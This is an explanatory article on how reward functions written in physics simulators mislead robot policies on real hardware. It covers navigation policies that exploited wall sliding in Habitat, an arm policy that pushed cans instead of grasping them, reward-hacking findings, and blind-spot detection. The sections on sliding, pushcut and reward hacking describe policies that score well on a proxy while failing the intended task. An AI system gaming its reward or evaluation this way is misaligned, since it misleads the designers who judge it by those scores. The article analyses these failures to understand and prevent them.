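# When a Reward Written in a Simulator Fails on a Real Robot

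## How a reward written in a simulator shapes what a robot does

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. Designers write a reward function, a formula that scores each step of behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the behaviour to increase the total score. In robotics, much of this training takes place in a physics simulator, and engineers then load the result onto a real robot. Designers often write and tune the reward function in the simulator too, and a function that works well there can favour the wrong behaviour on a real floor, with real motors and people walking past.

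### Training one robot

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained it to follow speed commands, run and get back up after a fall. The *state* is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment, including the height and speed of the trunk, the angle of every joint and the slipperiness of the ground. The robot senses only part of this. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), ANYmal's controller takes in the height and velocity of the trunk, the positions and velocities of the joints with a short history of them, and its own previous action. It also takes in a command of three numbers (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate). An *action* is a set of target positions for the joints, which the motors try to reach. A *transition*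 is the step from one state and action to the next state, and it can involve chance, since a foot may slip or hold. The *policy* is the learned rule for choosing an action based on what the robot senses, and ANYmal's policy is a neural network.

Take a simple reward for this robot as an illustration: at each step it gives up to one point for moving at the commanded speed and subtracts a little for motor effort. The algorithm tries to raise the total over many steps, with later steps counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: the total is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point a hundred steps away counts for 0.37 of a point now, and a robot that earned one point at every step forever would reach a total of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. (If the policy makes fifty decisions a second,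 a hundred steps is two seconds, and anything ten seconds away has almost no weight. The same $\gamma$ means something else at another control interval, the time between one decision and the next.)

During training, the algorithm runs the policy many times and shifts the network towards the actions that came before high total rewards. If the reward formula has no term for vases, knocking one over has no effect on training, even if anyone watching would see the problem. The network usually stays fixed after training, so the real robot computes no reward and carries out the behaviour it learned from the reward in the simulator.

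### Why the training happens in a simulator

An untrained policy moves more or less at random, so a real robot running one would fall often. Hwangbo and colleagues write that training on real robots, particularly ones that have to balance, is complicated and expensive, which is a practical reason to train in simulation instead. Simulation is also fast. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) ran thousands of simulated ANYmals at once on the graphics processor of a single workstation. They trained a walking policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in twenty, then moved the policies to the real robot.

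Every simulator is an approximation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) details the discrepancies. On a real robot, battery voltage drops under load, gears have play in them, friction changes with speed and motors respond with a lag. Simulators commonly simplify these effects or leave them out. The sim-to-real gap is the resulting difference in performance, measured by running the same policy in the simulator and on the robot, scoring both runs by the same measure, and subtracting one score from the other. The paper separates this gap from the differences between the simulator and reality. The distinction is useful because no simulator can copy reality exactly, and none needs to as long as the policy tolerates the differences that remain.

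One way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality is to improve the simulator. For ANYmal, the researchers combined rigid-body physics with a neural network trained on data from the real motors. Another way is domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction, mass and delay during training so that the policy has to cope with a range of simulators and, with luck, with reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) credits simulators that are "wrong" on purpose with dramatic progress in moving policies to real robots. But this kind of randomization varies only the physics. Every copy of the simulator uses the same reward formula, so a term missing from the formula is missing throughout training.

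### How the reward enters the gap

Most work on the sim-to-real gap concerns physics and sensors. In *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) count the reward as a separate source of the gap, alongside observations, actions and transitions, and describe two ways it contributes.

A simulator affects the reward in two ways. First, researchers tend to design the reward using whatever simulator they have, instead of measuring what matters in the real world, so the formula covers the situations and actions that come up in that simulator. The real robot then meets cases the formula doesn't cover, or the policy takes actions the designers did not expect, and performance drops or safety suffers. Second, many simulators carry out an action instantly and allow only a coarse set of actions, while a real machine responds late and moves continuously. Da and colleagues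 argue that because reward depends on action, errors in delay and in action resolution (how finely the size of an action can be set) carry over into the reward.

Da and colleagues assert both routes in a short passage of a long survey and test neither, so their account is best treated as a hypothesis to test on real robots. The design route is plausible. The action route is harder to pin down, because the survey already lists the same delay as a fault of the actions. If a command to brake takes effect a tenth of a second late and the robot hits a wall, a penalty for collisions is still correct, and the error is in the simulator's physics. Timing can change what a reward formula measures, for example when the formula penalises the change between consecutive commands and the commands start to come twice as often, but that is a narrower claim than the survey's.

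The remedies that Da and colleagues list have a related weakness. A prominent one, potential-based shaping, speeds up learning by adding a bonus for progress in a form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it cannot repair a reward whose optimal policy is wrong. A more relevant method they cite changes the simulated reward until the robot's simulated motion resembles its motion in the target environment, but this requires data from that environment.

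### Three faults that look alike on the robot

When a robot that did well in simulation does something stupid or dangerous in the laboratory, there are at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different repair. To tell them apart, it helps to distinguish the proxy reward, the formula the policy trained on, from the true reward, a measure of what the designers wanted.

When a policy fails on a real robot, the reward formula may be wrong everywhere. In that case the policy already behaves badly in the simulator, but people missed it because the score was high. The formula may instead rank behaviour acceptably in the simulator but wrongly in the real world, which is reward mismatch in the strict sense. Or the formula may be fine but the simulated physics wrong, so the policy learns behaviour that works in the simulator but not on the robot. Engineers can tell these faults apart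 if they can score both the simulated and real runs on the reward and on how well the robot did the intended task.

| Fault | Simulator, proxy reward | Simulator, true reward | Real robot, proxy reward | Real robot, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula wrong everywhere | high | low | high | low |
| Formula adequate only in the simulator | high | high | high | low |
| Formula right, physics wrong | high | high | low | low |

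Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, provide an example of the bottom row. They used two laboratory machines: a plate that two motors tilt to bring a ball to its centre, and a cart that moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. The ball task has an uncontroversial reward, which is highest when the ball sits still in the middle and the motors use little voltage. Policies trained on a single simulator, with the manufacturer's values for masses and friction, solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, with 40 trials per policy for the ball and 10 for the pole, they succeeded twice with the ball and never with the pole. The researchers suspect that the friction value was the problem for the ball and wear on a plastic gear for the cart. Policies trained with randomized physics mostly succeeded on the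 hardware, so the reward formula probably didn't cause the failures.

Two things complicate the diagnosis in practice. First, engineers may be unable to compute the proxy reward on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated rewards often rely on privileged information, such as exact collisions, that the robot's sensors don't supply. Muratore and colleagues had to calculate their real-world rewards from noisy measurements, whereas the simulator gave them the exact state. Second, engineers can sometimes fix the same problem by changing either the reward or the simulated physics. Simulated motors tolerate jerky commands that real ones do not. An engineer can model the motor better or add a penalty for jerky commands to the reward, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe as common practice. If a robot without the penalty shakes itself apart, either repair would have worked,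 so I doubt there is a single answer to whether the reward or the simulator was at fault.

### Three ways for a formula to be wrong

The table sorts faults by where they show up. Wrong formulas also differ in how they depart from what the designers wanted. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three types and illustrates them with simulated highway traffic. The examples below apply them to a walking robot that carries parcels.

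- **Misweighting.** The formula contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. It gives points for speed and subtracts points for motor effort, but it subtracts too little, and the robot gallops everywhere and wears out its gears.
- **Wrong concept** (Pan and colleagues call it ontological). The formula measures a different quantity from the one the designers had in mind. They want parcels to arrive quickly and reward the robot's average speed. A fast detour then scores better than a slow shortcut.
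- **Too narrow a scope.** The formula measures the right quantity over too small a part of the world. It penalises collisions in the parcel room, where the designers placed simulated furniture, and ignores them in the corridor.

Any of these can be wrong everywhere or only outside the simulator. The light penalty on effort does no visible harm if simulated gears never wear out. A collision penalty that covers one room is adequate in a simulator that contains only that room, so narrow scope is the closest match to the design route that Da and colleagues describe. A wrong formula does not always produce a bad policy. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies, in traffic and three other settings, and only five led to a drop in true reward.

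### How much a small error can cost

How bad can it get if the simulator is only slightly off? There is a standard result on this, the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 for a different purpose (the study of exploration). Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, state it for exactly the case of an imperfect simulator. Take one fixed policy and run it in both worlds. Its value, the expected discounted total of reward, differs between them by at most

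$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(e_R + \frac{\gamma\, e_P\, R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $e_R$ is the largest error in the reward at any single step, and the reward per step ranges from zero to $R_{\max}$. The symbol $e_P$ stands for the largest error in the transitions, measured by total variation, which is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states.

The proof compares the two worlds over one step. The rewards differ by at most $e_R$. A share $e_P$ of the probability also goes to the wrong next state, in the worst case to a state worth nothing instead of one worth the maximum, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. From the next step on, the same gap $D$ can arise again, discounted by $\gamma$. So $D \le e_R + \gamma e_P R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the formula.

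Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, so that the best possible total is 100, and both errors are 0.01. The reward error contributes at most $0.01/0.01 = 1$, and the transition error at most $0.99 \times 0.01/0.01^2 = 99$. An error of one per cent in the physics could apparently eliminate almost all of the total, while an error of the same size in the reward could reduce it by at most one point.

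That is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof misplaces a fresh one per cent of the probability at every step, and after enough steps it has misplaced more than there is. They count only the probability that is still in the right place, which shrinks by at most a factor of $1-e_P$ per step, and arrive at an exact worst case. With $R_{\max} = 1$ it is

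$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-e_P)}.$$

With the same numbers this comes to about 50 points out of 100, of which the transitions alone account for 49.7. Their proof that the bound cannot be made smaller uses a world with two states, which can be pictured as a walking robot. The robot earns one point per step while it is upright, and once it falls it never gets up and earns nothing more. It never falls in the simulator, so its value there is 100, but the real robot has a one per cent chance of falling at each step, which lowers its value to about 50. If that chance is only 0.1 per cent, the old formula gives a loss of 9.9 and the exact one a loss of 9.0, so the correction matters mainly when $e_P$ is about as large as $1-\gamma$ or larger.

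Even the exact figure describes a worst case, in which every error pushes the robot from the best state to the worst and the robot can never recover. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the lemma that replaces the largest transition error with the average error over the states and actions the policy meets in the simulator. A simulator can therefore be badly wrong about ice with little effect on a robot that stays indoors. If the one-per-cent error occurs at only one step in a hundred, this version limits the loss to about 2 points.

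Total variation is also a strict measure for robots. If a foot always lands in one spot in the simulator and always lands a millimetre away in reality, the total-variation error is 1, the maximum. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for deterministic environments based on the distance between the two predicted states, again with one term for the reward and one for the dynamics. It holds only if small differences in state do not grow much from step to step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy and the physics together may increase a difference by at most about one per cent per step, and a robot that is about to tip over will break that condition.

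$e_R$ is a maximum over all states and actions. Suppose a formula is exactly right everywhere except on stairs, where it gives a full point for behaviour that deserves none. Then $e_R$ is 1, not 0.01, and the reward term alone allows a loss of all 100 points. An omission of the kind that Da and colleagues describe has the same effect, with no error in most places and a very large one in the situation that nobody modelled. The comparison of 1 point with 99, or with 50, therefore doesn't show how much of a failure is due to the reward and how much to the physics. The lemma does support the narrower conclusion that small errors spread evenly over the reward are fairly harmless, while small errors in the physics can be harmful because they accumulate.

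### What optimisation adds

The lemma takes the policy as given, but training searches through a huge number of policies for one with a high simulated score. A policy can get such a score by being good or by happening to benefit from the simulator's mistakes. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from choosing the wrong policy can therefore reach twice the bound. The simulated score may be too high by the full bound for the policy that is best in the simulator, and too low by the same amount for the policy that is best in reality. With the numbers above, the loss can reach twice 50, or 100, so no guarantee remains.

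Muratore and colleagues call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias, and they show that it arises even if the errors in the simulator's parameters are unbiased. A made-up case makes it easy to see why. Take a hundred policies that are all worth 50 points in reality, and let the simulator misjudge each one by a random amount, typically 5 points up or down. Pick the one with the highest simulated score. That score will be around 62, and on the real robot the policy will earn 50. Nobody made a systematic mistake; the selection did it. The bias shrinks as the policy trains on more randomized simulators, because a lucky error in one of them rarely recurs in the rest. (This assumes that reality lies within the range of the randomization, which, as Muratore and colleagues concede, nobody can guarantee.)

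Errors in the reward do not average out in this way, because the formula is identical in all the simulators. If anything, more search makes the problem worse. When Pan and colleagues gave their policies larger networks, longer training or finer actions, the proxy reward often rose or held steady while the true reward fell. This is called reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly on the proxy through behaviour that does badly on the true measure. A reward that produces sensible behaviour with a small network and a short training run may therefore still fail with a better optimiser.

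## Navigation robots that learned to slide along simulated walls

Habitat is a simulator in which virtual robots drive through 3D scans of real homes and offices. By the end of 2019, its users had trained policies that seemed to have mastered a basic navigation task. When researchers put such policies on a real robot, the simulator scores poorly predicted its performance. They traced much of the problem to collisions, because the simulator let robots slide along walls they hit and the real robot did not slide.

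### The task and its reward

In PointGoal navigation, a robot starts in an unfamiliar building and must reach a point given by its distance and direction. It has a camera and a position sensor, but no map. It can move forward 25 cm, turn left or right by a fixed angle, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained a policy on this task for 2.5 billion steps, which they compare to 80 years of human experience. In buildings outside the training set, the policy failed about once in a thousand runs, and its routes came within 3 per cent of the shortest possible.

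Their reward pays for progress at every step and charges a small fee for time:

$$r_t = -\Delta_t - 0.01$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the change in the remaining distance to the goal, in metres along the shortest walkable route. At the end of the run the policy also receives 2.5 times its SPL (success weighted by path length), which is

$$\text{SPL} = S\,\frac{l}{\max(l,\,p)}.$$

$S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $l$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p$ is the length of the route the robot took.

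If the goal is 5 m away and rewards are not discounted, the progress rewards add up to about 5 points on any successful run, because a robot that loses ground on a detour has to regain it. Only the per-step penalty and the final bonus favour a short route. A robot that travels 5.5 m has an SPL of 0.91, so it loses 0.23 points of bonus and another 0.02 for two extra steps. The formula has no term for touching a wall.

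### How a collision became a shortcut

A robot that drove into a wall in Habitat slid along it instead of stopping. Many simulators and game engines allow this sliding because it makes control smooth for human players. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) name two other simulators, MINOS and DeepMind Lab, that have it on by default. A forward action into a wall at an angle therefore still moved the robot along the wall, and a policy could use this to get around a corner.

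The way Habitat measured the route made this more attractive. For each action it took the straight line between the robot's position before and after, even if the robot had slid around something in between. Suppose one forward action carries the robot 12.5 cm along one side of a square corner and 12.5 cm along the other. The robot has covered 25 cm, but Habitat counts the diagonal, 17.7 cm, which runs through the wall. (The $\max$ in the formula keeps SPL from rising above 1, so a policy can't gain from such savings without limit. It can use them to cancel detours elsewhere.)

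The real robot, a small wheeled platform called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that stop it on contact. The same forward action then makes no progress, incurs the usual 0.01 penalty, and leaves the robot against the wall. It usually has to turn before it can continue.

This looks mostly like a fault in the simulator's physics. Once the collision rule is right, a robot stuck against a wall earns little under the training formula, as it should. But the reward is partly at fault too. The bonus used the straight-line measurement directly, and a penalty for contact would probably have kept policies off the walls even in a simulator that allowed sliding. Whether the missing penalty is a separate fault depends on the robot. One without bumpers could scrape along a wall and still collect nearly the full reward, which would be unacceptable in a home.

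### Nine policies in a room and its replica

Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy that beats another in the simulator also beats it on the robot. They trained nine policies for 500 million steps each, using the method of Wijmans and colleagues. The policies differed in their sensor, in whether the training simulator allowed sliding, and in actuation noise, which is the random error the simulator adds to each movement. The sensor was a colour camera, a depth camera, or a colour camera with a second network that estimated depth from its images.

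The researchers tested the robot in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room, with cardboard boxes as obstacles arranged in three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into Habitat, so that every real run had a simulated counterpart with the same start and goal. Each policy drove five routes in each layout, three times per route. In total, the policies made 405 runs on the robot and 405 in the replica. A real run took about six minutes, for a total of 40.5 hours of robot time.

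To compare the two sets of scores they defined the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). It is the ordinary Pearson correlation across policies. If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in the simulator and $y_i$ on the robot, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, then

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

An SRCC near 1 means better scores in the simulator go with better scores on the robot, and an SRCC near 0 means the simulator doesn't help in choosing between policies. The SRCC is different from the sim-to-real gap. If every policy scored 0.2 higher in the simulator than on the robot, the gap would be large but the SRCC would be 1.

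With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition that allowed sliding, the SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and 0.18 for success. Eight of the nine policies succeeded almost every time in the replica, but their success on the robot varied widely. When the policies were ranked by SPL, nine of the 36 pairs were in a different order on the robot than in the replica.

Without changing the policies, the researchers then searched for test settings that would raise the correlation, trying eleven levels of actuation noise with sliding on and off. The best combination was no sliding and no noise. The challenge had also used no noise, so the whole improvement comes from turning sliding off in the test simulator. The SRCC rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of swapped pairs fell to five.

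These figures are uncertain because they come from only nine policies. By the usual approximation, a 95 per cent interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75, and one around 0.844 from about 0.41 to 0.97. Kadian and colleagues also picked the winning setting out of 22 using the same nine policies and the same room in which they report the result, so the improvement might be smaller in a new room. The zero noise in that setting is also odd, because real robots do not move exactly as told. They suspect that their noise model matched the robot poorly.

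### What the robot's own scores show

Kadian and colleagues report SPL figures that are less dramatic than their statement that policies that learned to cheat by sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". People usually take from the study that the policies cheated in this way and then failed on the robot.

| Sensor | Sliding in training | Noise in training | Robot | Replica, sliding on | Replica, sliding off |
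|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | off | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | off | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth | on | 0 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | off | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | off | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | on | 0 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | off | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | off | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | on | 0 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

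On the robot, the three policies trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64, and the six trained without it scored between 0.33 and 0.74. With either kind of depth input, the policy trained with sliding scored between the two trained without it. With colour input, it scored well above both.

The table also cannot isolate the effect of sliding, because all the policies trained without sliding were trained with noise, and none of the others were. Noise clearly matters, because among the policies trained without sliding, the noisier training gave the better robot score for all three sensors. The study did not include a policy trained with neither sliding nor noise. If the trend continued down to zero noise, such a policy would score even lower, and sliding might look helpful by comparison.

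In the replica columns, allowing sliding during the test raised scores by an average of 0.20 for policies trained with sliding and 0.13 for those trained without it. Since the second group had never practised sliding, a good part of the misleading score came from an easier test, in which a robot that hits a wall can slide along it and keep going. Only the rest could come from a learned exploit.

A second test, in simulated buildings full of furniture, gives better evidence of harm. With sliding off, the scores of the three policies trained with sliding fell from 0.66, 0.56 and 0.62 to 0.35, 0.32 and 0.36. The other six policies scored between 0.36 and 0.59. This test had no actuation noise, which should, if anything, have favored the policies trained without noise. Policies that depend on sliding may therefore do badly in a cluttered home, but Kadian and colleagues did not test the robot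 in one. Their robot experiment supports the narrower conclusion that simulator scores with sliding on were a misleading guide to which policies were better.

### The setting that stayed on

The field reacted quickly. The organisers of the 2020 Habitat Challenge switched sliding off and cited the finding as their reason, as Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, explain. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, did the same and also counted any run with more than 40 collisions as a failure. (Because of the pandemic they used a second simulator in place of a robot, so their results are no further test of sliding on hardware.)

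But sliding remained on by default in Habitat, so anyone who forgot to change the setting trained with it. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, found a case of this in a harder task, where the robot receives a photograph taken at the goal instead of coordinates. A published method called FGPrompt had reported 92 per cent success with a small network that learned everything from reward. This was close to the 94 per cent of DEBiT, a much larger network whose vision component was trained separately beforehand. Monaci and colleagues checked the code of six navigation projects and found that only FGPrompt left sliding on, which they confirmed by running its code.

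They then retrained both kinds of network, changing only the sliding setting. The robot study lacked this comparison. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Training and test | Small network | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding in both | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| Sliding in neither | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Sliding in training, none in the test | 54.6 | 59.5 |
| The same, after further training without sliding | 65.7 | 79.6 |

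The small network's apparent parity with DEBiT depended on the setting. The third row shows what training with sliding does to a policy that must later manage without it. It hurt DEBiT by 22 points but helped the small network by 23. Monaci and colleagues conjecture that without sliding, the small network gets stuck so often that it rarely sees the goal and never learns to recognise it. Sliding lets it reach the goal and train its vision. DEBiT already has that skill, so it picks up only the bad habit of relying on sliding. When policies with this habit failed in the stricter simulator, they mostly ran out of time far from the goal, likely because they were stuck against an obstacle.

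The reward function in these experiments gave credit for success and progress and penalized time, but it did not include path length, so straight-line measurement can't explain the effect. Being able to bump into things and keep moving is enough to produce it. The experiments were all in simulation, so how sliding in training directly affects a real robot remains unmeasured. It may be sensible to begin training with sliding and finish without it, at least for networks that start with no visual skill. Even with this schedule, the small network stayed well behind DEBiT.

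### Unexpected strategies in robot arms

Policies have long exploited physics engines. Kadian and colleagues mention simulated creatures that evolved to be tall and fall over instead of walking, and hide-and-seek players that surfed on top of obstacles. The problem came up again in 2025 and 2026 with robot arms. A common approach there starts with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model first learns to imitate human demonstrations, then improves through reinforcement learning.

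For the second stage, *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) set the reward to 1 if the arm completed the task and 0 if it didn't. One simulated task was to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, carried it and set it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead, and did the same in a task that required placing one object beside another. The researchers call this "pushcut" and treat it as a welcome discovery, since pushing and grasping earn the same reward.

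Pushing a can is less clearly an exploit than sliding through the corner of a wall, because a real robot can push a can. But the push depends throughout on friction between the can and the table, which simulators simplify. If the real can sticks and tips over, the success-only reward was adequate and the simulated physics caused the failure. If the can arrives safely but the owner wanted it lifted, because the table scratches or the can is open, the reward omitted that requirement.

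Li and colleagues report pushcut only in simulation, so the published results don't show whether it would work on a real robot. They did test their method on real arms, with 50 trials per task, but the tasks were stacking bowls, placing an empty cup, picking up a bottle and ringing a bell. Average success rose from 17.5 per cent after imitation alone to 38.5 per cent after reinforcement learning in the simulator, so that training did carry over, but unevenly. Bowl stacking reached 76 per cent in the simulator and 70 per cent on the arms, while the cup task fell from 94 per cent to 10. (The paper's text lists handing over a block as the second real task, but its results table lists the cup. The simulator figure for the block is 58 per cent, so the drop is large either way.) The imitation-only policy also fell on the cup task, from 77 per cent to 2, which suggests that the problem existed before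 reinforcement learning could exploit the simulator.

Other groups have replaced the physics engine with a learned world model, a video generator that takes the current camera image and a planned movement and produces the images that should follow. A second network classifies the generated images as showing success or failure. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show a case in which the model generates a successful grasp but the real attempt fails. They call this a hallucination, meaning a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. In such a system, a false image of a grasped object also produces a false reward for grasping it, so the physics and the reward are wrong at the same time.

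Sliding was a single rule, and switching it off took one line in a settings file. A world model's errors can't be switched off this way because they are spread through a large network. They grow during a run, since each generated image becomes the input for the next. They also change during training as the policy improves and makes movements that were rare in the world model's training data, where its predictions are least reliable.

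Jiang and colleagues respond by shortening the imagined runs, starting many of them from recorded images close to the difficult moment, and retraining the world model on fresh runs of the improved policy. They compared this method with WMPO, an earlier one that treats its world model as an ordinary simulator, on benchmark tasks that run in a physics simulator. With one demonstration per task, imitation alone achieved a 13.8 per cent success rate on the longest tasks. WMPO did not improve that rate, while the new method raised it to 35.8 per cent. The two methods also use different video generators, so the safeguards may not account for all of the improvement. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate network to score how far each imagined run has departed from reality, so that suspect runs count for less.

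Unlike pushcut, these world-model policies were run on real robots. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several cameras and to multi-stage tasks, in which the policy practises each stage separately from its own starting point. Across six tasks on real robots, average success rose by 16.7 percentage points over imitation alone, and on a four-stage task of packing a phone it rose from 30 to 75 per cent. Training in an imperfect world model can evidently improve a real robot's performance. But the comparisons are only with imitation, so they don't show how often a policy without the safeguards would learn a grasp that works only in the generated video.

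## Situations missing from the simulator, from ambulances to lava

A simulator may have a wrong rule for something it contains, such as one that lets robots slide along walls, or it may leave something out entirely. If no ambulance appears in a driving simulator, a policy that would block one loses no points in training, and the designers get no hint that the reward function needs a term for giving way. Researchers have proposed two main remedies. One is to predict where the policy is likely to go wrong, so that the robot can ask a person for help there. The other is to trust the written reward only in the kind of world the designers wrote it for.

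### Blind spots

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learns to drive, turn and stop in simulated traffic without emergency vehicles. On a real road, its sensors register an ambulance as just another large vehicle, and it keeps driving when it should pull over.

Write $s_{sim}$ for a state as the robot represents it and $s_{real}$ for a state of the real world. Many real states can share one representation, such as a road with an ambulance behind the car and the same road with a white van. The trained policy takes the action $\pi_{sim}(s_{sim})$ in all of them. Let $A(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in real state $s$, and 0 if it is acceptable. Then $s_{sim}$ is a blind spot if

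$$\exists\, s_{real} \mapsto s_{sim} \ \text{ such that } \ A(s_{real}, \pi_{sim}(s_{sim})) = 1,$$

that is, if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one real state that looks the same to the robot.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute these errors to missing features, meaning the robot has no reading that distinguishes one real state from the other. The reward is incomplete too, and a repair needs simulated ambulances, a way to detect them and a penalty for obstructing them. If engineers add the penalty but no ambulances, the penalty never applies. If they add ambulances that look like vans to the car's sensors, the policy has to treat both alike, so the car pulls over for both or for neither. If they add ambulances and a good detector but no penalty, nothing in training favours giving way.

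### What a person's feedback can establish

The method relies on a person who can see what the robot's sensors miss to find blind spots. It converts the person's feedback into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels on states as the robot represents them.

One "unacceptable" label is enough to meet the definition, which requires only one bad real state, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule out such a state, because they may all have come from vans. Suppose one large white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance. After a thousand safe encounters, there is still a 37 per cent chance that none of them involved an ambulance ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$), and it takes about 3,000 encounters to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

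The person can give feedback by correcting the robot or by demonstrating the task. With corrections, the person watches the robot act and steps in when it does something unacceptable, so not stepping in counts as approval. With demonstrations, the person does the task, and software compares each action with what the policy would have done. A mismatch is weaker evidence of a mistake than a correction is, since both actions may be acceptable. For example, a person might change lanes on an empty road where the policy would stay in its lane.

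Demonstrations and corrections also cover different states. A good driver stays far from the situations a bad policy gets into, so demonstrations contain few of them. Corrections follow the policy's own path, so they cover states closer to the danger.

An algorithm then estimates how often each kind of label is wrong and combines the labels for each state. A classifier extends the result to states that nobody has labelled. This step assumes that blind spots correlate with something the robot can sense, such as a vehicle's size or colour. The assumption is hard to avoid, because if ambulances looked like any other vehicle to the sensors, every encounter with another vehicle would be a blind spot by the definition above, and the car would have to ask for help all the time.

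### Two games with a hidden danger

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple computer games. They trained a policy on one version of each game, then changed the rules to stand in for the real world. In Catcher, a paddle moves under falling fruit and earns more the closer it is. In the changed version, some fruit is bad, and the paddle earns more by moving away from it and loses 100 points for being directly underneath. In Flappy Bird, a bird flies through gaps between pipes and earns a small bonus for flying high. In the changed version, it loses 100 points for flying high near copper pipes. The policies have no input for the type of fruit or the pipe material.

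In both games the training formula gives full reward to behaviour that is dangerous in the changed world, so these are cases of reward mismatch in the strict sense. A program with full information about the changed game stood in for the person. A strict version accepted only the best action, and a lenient one rejected only serious mistakes.

The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if most flagged states are real blind spots and most blind spots get flagged. In Catcher, with the strict supervisor and labels for randomly chosen states, F1 on unlabelled states was 0.99. But nobody can place a real car in random states. When the labels came from the strict supervisor's corrections or demonstrations instead, F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.48. The lenient supervisor's corrections gave 0.52 and its demonstrations 0.27.

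The next table shows how this affected the bird, which requested the right action whenever it reached a predicted blind spot. In "reviewed" demonstrations, the supervisor afterward checked each mismatch and said whether the policy's action would have been acceptable.

| Source of the labels | Reward, strict | Steps with a question | Reward, lenient | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
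| None, never asks | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |

With the lenient supervisor's corrections, the bird recovered more than half of the lost reward by asking at one step in seven. The remaining loss is still large. Compared with always asking, it amounts to about 1.4 of the 100-point penalties, down from 3.3 without any questions. For a danger on the scale of a road accident, that would be nowhere near good enough. (The researchers weighted missed blind spots and needless questions equally, and an engineer could choose a more cautious threshold.)

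In the last row, the system surprisingly did better with unreviewed demonstrations, even though reviewing the mismatches gives it more accurate information. The demonstrator flew low from the start. The reviewer confirmed that the policy's slightly different actions in those early, safe states were acceptable, so the bird stopped asking for help there. It went on to fly high, into states for which it had no labels. Without the review, the system treated every disagreement as a danger, so it kept asking for help.

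*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, identifies a similar weakness in corrections. The supervisor steps in before the robot reaches the worst states, so those states never get a label. The proposed fix estimates which states tend to follow which, then extends each "unacceptable" label to the states likely to come in the next few steps. In Catcher, this worked about as well as collecting labels while the policy ran uncorrected, which nobody could allow with a real car.

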